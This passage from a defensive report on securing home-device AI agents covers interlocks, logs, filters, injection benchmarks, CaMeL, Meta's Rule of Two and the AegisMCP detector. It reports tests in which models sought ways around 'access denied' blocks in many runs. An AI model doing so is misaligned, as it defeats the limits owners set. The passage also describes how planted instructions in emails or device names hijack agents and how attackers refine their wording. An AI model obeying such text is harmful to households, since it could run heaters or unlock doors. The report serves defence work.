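In the heater example, DCP would stop the request for 72 degrees but not one for 25 degrees in an empty house, because 25 is within the range. Its tokens don't restrict which values the agent can set or how often it can send a command. DCP also performs most of its checks in the Bridge, so a device that accepts unsigned messages will carry out commands from anyone who can reach it directly.

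### Physical limits and industrial interlocks

Limits inside the device still work when an attacker has bypassed the Bridge or the platform. Many fan heaters have a thermal cut-out, a switch that disconnects the power if the heater gets too hot. It can prevent overheating when clothing blocks the air vent, even if an agent keeps sending "on". It doesn't turn off a heater that is working normally, even if someone in the room is already dangerously warm.

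A timer can reduce the remaining risk. If a smart plug switches itself off after an hour, a heater won't run all week if a schedule fails. The timer should run in the plug so that it still works if the platform crashes. A plug that measures power could also address the mislabelled "plug 3". If the owner sets a limit of 100 watts for a lamp, the plug can switch off as soon as a heater draws far more. Neither measure prevents harm in the first moments after the heater comes on.

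Garage doors need a check for anything in the doorway. Many motorized openers flash a light or sound a warning before closing the door by remote command, and reverse the door if something interrupts a beam across the opening. These measures could protect the cyclist in the earlier example, whether the command came from an agent or a replayed radio signal, but they wouldn't stop the agent from opening the door for a thief.

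Rate limits restrict repeated commands. The MCP specification requires servers to limit how often a client can call their tools, but it doesn't set a number. A limit of one garage command per minute would prevent an agent from sending 20 in quick succession after an unclear error message, but it wouldn't block the first one. Urgent commands such as "stop" need an exception, because delaying them could make an accident worse.

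An interlock prevents a machine from operating unless a safety condition holds. A saw's interlock, for example, might keep the motor off while the guard is open, whatever command the control software sends. If an agent misread a work order and tried to start the saw while someone had the guard open to change the blade, the motor would stay off. But the interlock checks only the guard, so the agent could still start the saw with the guard closed and the wrong material in place.

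*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* applies a similar separation to AI. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical processes, such as those in factories, water treatment and building systems. The document is voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote it with partners including agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, and NSA (2025) announced it on 3 December.

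The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They recommend limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved and defining safe operating bounds for devices. Operators should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before an operator notices them, so human approval alone isn't enough for fast processes.

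They also prefer that systems send data out of the control network rather than give an AI system permanent access to it. Many home agents instead rely on access from outside. Claude, for example, needs to reach Home Assistant from the internet. An owner who only wants a daily energy report could have Home Assistant send the readings to the AI application instead. That would prevent the agent from operating a heater, although the readings could still reveal when the house is empty.

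A small workshop that connects a machine through MCP may, like a home, have no safety engineer or separate test system. It can still follow the main principle by keeping emergency stops and guard interlocks outside the agent's control.

### Logs, alerts, undo and an off switch

If a harmful command passes every check, the owner has to find out soon enough to limit the damage. A useful log records the exact tool and inputs, the account that sent them, the result of the policy check, who approved the command, and what the device reported afterwards. The industrial guidance recommends recording the AI system under its own identity, not one shared with a person or ordinary machine. In a home, this could be the agent's separate account.

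The agent shouldn't be able to edit the device platform's log. Even a complete log can't prevent harm, and the platform's log won't show what led the agent to send a command, such as an email it read. The host therefore needs its own record of what the agent read, with timestamps the owner can match to the platform's log.

Alerts are more useful while an action is still in progress. The platform could notify the owner whenever an agent turns on a heater, and again if the heater is still running after 20 minutes. These alerts would reveal an injected command even if the agent left it out of its summary. But the platform should reserve alerts for a few important events, since people can learn to ignore them as they do permission requests. An alert is also of little use to an owner who is offline, such as on a flight without internet access.

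Undo works well for settings. Before an agent changes a thermostat, the platform can save the old value and offer to restore it. But restoring the previous state isn't always safe. If a heater was on when someone was home, undoing a later "off" command could switch it back on in an empty house, so the platform should run the policy check again before it restores anything. Undo also can't make thawed food safe again after an agent has left the freezer off all day.

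An off switch should disconnect the agent without the agent's cooperation. ATM, for example, lets the owner revoke individual tokens, and has a switch that disables all of them and closes their connections. A platform could also disconnect an agent automatically after several refused commands. Claude Code's automatic mode similarly returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A limit on refused commands would interrupt an agent that keeps looking for a way around a rule, but not one that causes harm with its first permitted command.

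Disconnecting the agent doesn't turn off a heater that is already running. The owner should first make the devices safe, using the platform's app or the devices' own controls, and then cancel the agent's access and check for routines it left behind. If the heater is unsafe and the app isn't responding, the quickest fix is to unplug the heater, which requires someone to be at home.

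## Defences inside the agent

The host and the model, unlike the device platform, have both the command and the email that led to it, so they are better placed to detect that the user asked for a summary of the day and that the request for heat came only from a stranger. Training and filters can make the agent less likely to send such a command. A host can also prevent outside text from starting any device action, which rules out some commands completely but makes the agent less useful.

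### Training the model

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model with planted instructions and reward it for completing the user's task anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained for this purpose through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two attack programs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The team retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 of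 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

The sample of 40 tasks is small, and the team chose the tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the larger collection did worse in three of the team's four comparisons. The researchers suspect that attack programs keep rewording a few tricks, so the model learns to resist those and little else. If so, it is uncertain how well a model trained mostly on malicious emails and web pages would resist an instruction hidden in a lamp's name.

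The team's own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack program for finding new techniques and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%, so the added safety didn't come from refusing to work.

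### Filters around the model

A host can scan outside text with a classifier, as Google does for Gemini, or mark the text so that the model can recognize it. A simpler defence is to check the form of a tool's result. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on system-level monitoring, suggest flagging unexpected fields, oversized strings, and sentences where a true-or-false value belongs. This suits device data, since a temperature should be a number and a lamp's name is usually short. It helps less with emails, which have no fixed form.

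The measured benefit of filters varies widely. In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic found that its older safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. VentureBeat reports on a test of a browser agent running the later Opus 4.8, in which an adaptive attacker changed its text in response to the model's behaviour. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

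Filters can also remove information the agent needs. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack in the Waterloo experiment, the agent using PromptGuard completed only 16% of the user's tasks. If a home agent's filter discarded a whole event log because of one suspicious device name, the agent could miss a leak alarm in the same log.

Someone who runs a Claude model in OpenClaw gets the model's training, but not necessarily the filters that Anthropic built for its own browser extension.

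### Injection tests of current models

Several developers report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and collects attacks through public competitions. In one competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing, and they succeeded at least once against every model (Dziemian, 2026). The benchmark replays selected attacks against other models and estimates how often at least one of up to 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario.

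The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from its system card, a developer's report on a model's tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives its browser result. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The scores for the other three models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

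| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks succeeded | Could attackers adapt to this model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | No |
| Claude Opus 5, as a browser agent | 129 browser scenarios | Not stated | 0% | Probably, since the Opus 4.8 test was adaptive |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% | No |
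| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per attack | 0.21% | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | Probably not |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.5% | Probably not |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% | Probably not |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported injection test. According to its summary, Opus 5.5 is also more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In separate tests, it refused harmful requests made directly to the agent less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated. That could matter on a shared kitchen tablet, where the person typing might make the malicious request.

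Small differences in the table don't establish a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, scored 20.0% within 15 attempts in the comparison published with Opus 5 and 27.0% in the one published with Astra, so the tests or their settings must have differed. OpenAI's 0.21% figure also calls for caution, because OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in the test. Results against the attacks that people devised for Gray Swan's competitions are probably a better guide to how an agent would handle a malicious email from a stranger.

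The gap between the leading models and Nemotron is too large to explain this way. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and iAfrica reports that such models were generally easier to manipulate. Some owners run a local model to keep camera descriptions and movement records in the house, but that model may be much less resistant to injection.

Cheaper models from the same company can also be less resistant to hidden commands. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. A user might choose a budget model for a home agent that checks sensors every few minutes.

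### Tests with home devices

OpenAI says the scenarios in Gray Swan's benchmark cover coding, computer use and tool use, with harms such as data theft and unauthorized payments. The published descriptions of these tests don't mention lamps, heaters or locks.

Older research came slightly closer to testing agents that control physical devices. *InjecAgent* (2024) planted instructions in tool results across 1,054 cases, and a GPT-4 agent followed them about 24% of the time. The tools were simulated, but they included a smart lock, and one planted instruction told the agent to give another person permanent access. *AgentDojo* (2024) has no home devices, but it replaced fixed cases with working simulations of email, banking, travel and office chat, so researchers could measure both whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

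Yang adapted AgentDojo's attack templates for the smart-lamp experiment described earlier, and the models obeyed the planted instruction in about 4% of the recorded calls. The true rate per attempt was probably lower, because Yang left out every prompt that a model answered without calling a tool. The five models came from Chinese developers, and the test didn't include Claude, GPT or Gemini.

An agent's use of a well-tested model therefore gives a device platform little reason to relax its rules. The platform usually can't verify which model the agent is using. Commands sent with the same token could come from Opus 5.5 one day and from a much weaker model the next, if the user changes a setting in the host. The platform should set its rules for the weaker model.

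### How repeated attempts add up

A low success rate for one attack can become a high one over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 200, this gives 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one does not help predict the result of the next. Real attempts seldom are. The table compares the formula's predictions with measured rates. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and apply to the model operating a computer through its screen without added safeguards.

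| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, and the error is largest over many attempts. This is probably because the one-attempt rate averages easy and hard scenarios. Suppose attacks never work in half of all scenarios and work 2% of the time in the other half. The average rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that the attacker will succeed in 87% of scenarios within 200 attempts, but the attacker will actually succeed in about 49%.

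An adaptive attacker may succeed more often than the formula predicts because p doesn't stay constant. An attacker who starts with a wording that works 0.1% of the time and finds one that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of success within the next five independent attempts. The attacker can search for that wording on their own account, with the same host and model, and send the victim only the final version. SafeBreach found its second attack on Gemini by trial and error. A single strange email to a household might therefore be the result of hundreds of earlier attempts.

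Attackers can also spread their attempts over many homes. An email that works 0.2% of the time would succeed in 20 of 10,000 homes on average. If those homes all use the same model and similar tools, the results will tend to be similar across homes, so the email may fail in all of them or work in far more than 20.

### Teaching the model to ask first

A developer can instruct the model to ask the user for confirmation before consequential actions. OpenAI tested this policy in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources made mistakes easy. The policy cut the share of tasks with a harmful unintended outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its data leaks didn't fall.

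Instructions of this kind could help with "plug 3", since an agent might ask what is plugged in before switching it on. But they depend on the model's judgement, which an injected sentence can also influence. The policy check described earlier blocks the command to switch on the heater regardless of what the model concludes.

Agents also differ in how they react to a refusal. In another of OpenAI's tests, models met an obstacle such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards. In a house, an agent that can't turn on the bedroom heater might try a script, a routine or another tool server that controls the same plug. A platform that refuses a command should therefore refuse it on every route to the device.

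Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that its model is much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside its limits. This is the developer's own finding, and it doesn't show how the model would judge whether switching on an oven is reversible.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

After training, the same model still reads both the user's request and the stranger's email. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that uses a separate model for each. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the plan but never reads emails or other tool results. A quarantined model reads those but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and tracks where each piece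 of data came from.

Suppose a user says, "Set the hall thermostat to the temperature Anna asks for in her email." The privileged model might write this plan, shown here in simplified form:

```text
email  = find_latest_email(sender = "Anna")
target = extract_number(email, "the temperature Anna asks for")
set_temperature(device = "hall thermostat", value = target)
```

The interpreter then carries it out:

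1. It checks that the plan uses only tools the agent has.
2. It fetches the email and labels it as outside data.
3. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return a number. If the email also contains an order to turn on the bedroom heater, the quarantined model has no means of doing so.
4. The model returns 21. The interpreter gives this number the same label as the email.
5. Before calling the thermostat, the interpreter applies a policy. In a home, the policy could require that the device and the action come from the user's own words, and accept a labelled temperature only between 16 and 22 degrees.
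6. The call meets the policy, and the thermostat changes to 21.

The bedroom heater stays off however persuasive the email is, because the plan was complete before any model read the email. Sending more emails would not improve the chance of adding a heater command. An attacker who controls Anna's account can still choose the temperature within the permitted range, so the owner has to set that range sensibly.

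In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge.

Those tasks came from offices, banking and travel, and a home would add some difficulties. A user who says "hall lamp" may mean a device listed as "entrance light". To match the two, a model has to read the device list, which strangers may have been able to edit. If the quarantined model reads it, the choice of device depends on a labelled value, and a strict policy would refuse the command or ask the user. If the privileged model reads it, a hostile device name can influence the plan. The owner could approve a fixed list of names in advance and have the host treat any later change as outside data.

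Some requests don't fit CaMeL's design. For "Do what the note on the fridge says", the note's text would have to determine the actions, which CaMeL prevents. The agent could read the note aloud and wait for the user to repeat the parts they want done. "Deal with anything that came up today" has the same problem, as does much troubleshooting, where the next step depends on the contents of the last log entry.

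CaMeL also doesn't stop attacks that only put false information in the text the user reads. In the earlier example of a summary of the day, an email could still make the quarantined model report that the front door was locked when it wasn't. CaMeL doesn't help if the privileged model misunderstands the user and plans to heat the wrong room. It probably doesn't stop poisoned tool descriptions either, because the privileged model reads them to write its plan.

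Microsoft has developed a related system called FIDES. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a way to prevent indirect prompt injection through information-flow control, which means tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go. This tracking needs reliable labels, which tool builders would supply under Chrome's advice, described earlier. A cautious host for home tools could label everything the user didn't type as untrusted, without deciding which tools to trust.

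### Meta's Rule of Two

Rebuilding a host around CaMeL is a job for its developer, but an owner can apply a simpler rule, the *Agents Rule of Two*, which Meta published in 2025. In one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent.

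| Home agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Can act or send | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes mail, camera events and history, with no device control, web access or outgoing mail | Yes | Yes | No | Can run alone |
| Controls the heating from the user's words and a device list the owner has checked | No | Yes | Yes | Can run alone |
| Lowers the blinds according to a web forecast and has no other access | Yes | No | Yes | Can run alone |
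| Reads mail and controls the heating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |

Treating the blinds as harmless is a judgement, and it would be wrong for a heater. A heater is a sensitive system even if the agent has no private data, so an agent that can switch one on already has two of the rule's three properties. Reading any text from a stranger adds the third. Under the rule, an agent that reads outside text should therefore not operate dangerous devices without approval.

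The hard part is making sure that a session contains no untrusted input. Outside text can come in through camera images, media titles, device names, a memory server or a memory saved from an earlier conversation. An owner who opens a new session for heating commands should therefore turn off shared memory as well as the mail tools. Supervision is also limited, because people often approve requests without checking them. The rule addresses only attacks, so an agent that satisfies it can still confuse two heaters.

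### AegisMCP: watching the agent's calls

AegisMCP, the intrusion detector for smart homes mentioned earlier, looks for attacks in the pattern of an agent's calls. It runs on a small computer in the house and doesn't need access to the model. It turns MCP activity into a graph that links agents, tool servers, tools, devices, outside addresses and sessions, and updates the graph as new calls arrive.

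The detector combines three kinds of evidence. It checks for connections it hasn't recorded before, such as a recipe server's first contact with an unknown address. It checks the order of calls within a session, such as a camera snapshot followed by an upload. It also uses details such as a newly installed server or changed permissions. An owner can add the output of a prompt filter.

AegisMCP's developers tested it in an emulated smart home with several MCP systems and on a bench with physical equipment. The attacks included instructions that led an agent to exceed its role, chains of tools that carried data out of the house, malicious server registration, and attempts to keep access afterwards. AegisMCP did better than detectors that examined only network traffic or only the sequence of events. It raised alerts in less than a second on a computer with an Intel N150, an inexpensive mini-PC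 processor, and no graphics chip. It was less accurate when either the evidence about call order or the evidence about installations and permissions was removed.

Anomaly detection suits attacks that leave an unusual trail, such as images going to an unknown server. A single command to turn on a bedroom heater would be harder to detect, because the owner may send the same command every winter evening. The detector would need to connect the command to the email the agent had read a moment earlier. If the user works in the Claude app, Anthropic's cloud may handle the mail calls, and a detector in the house would receive only the heater command.
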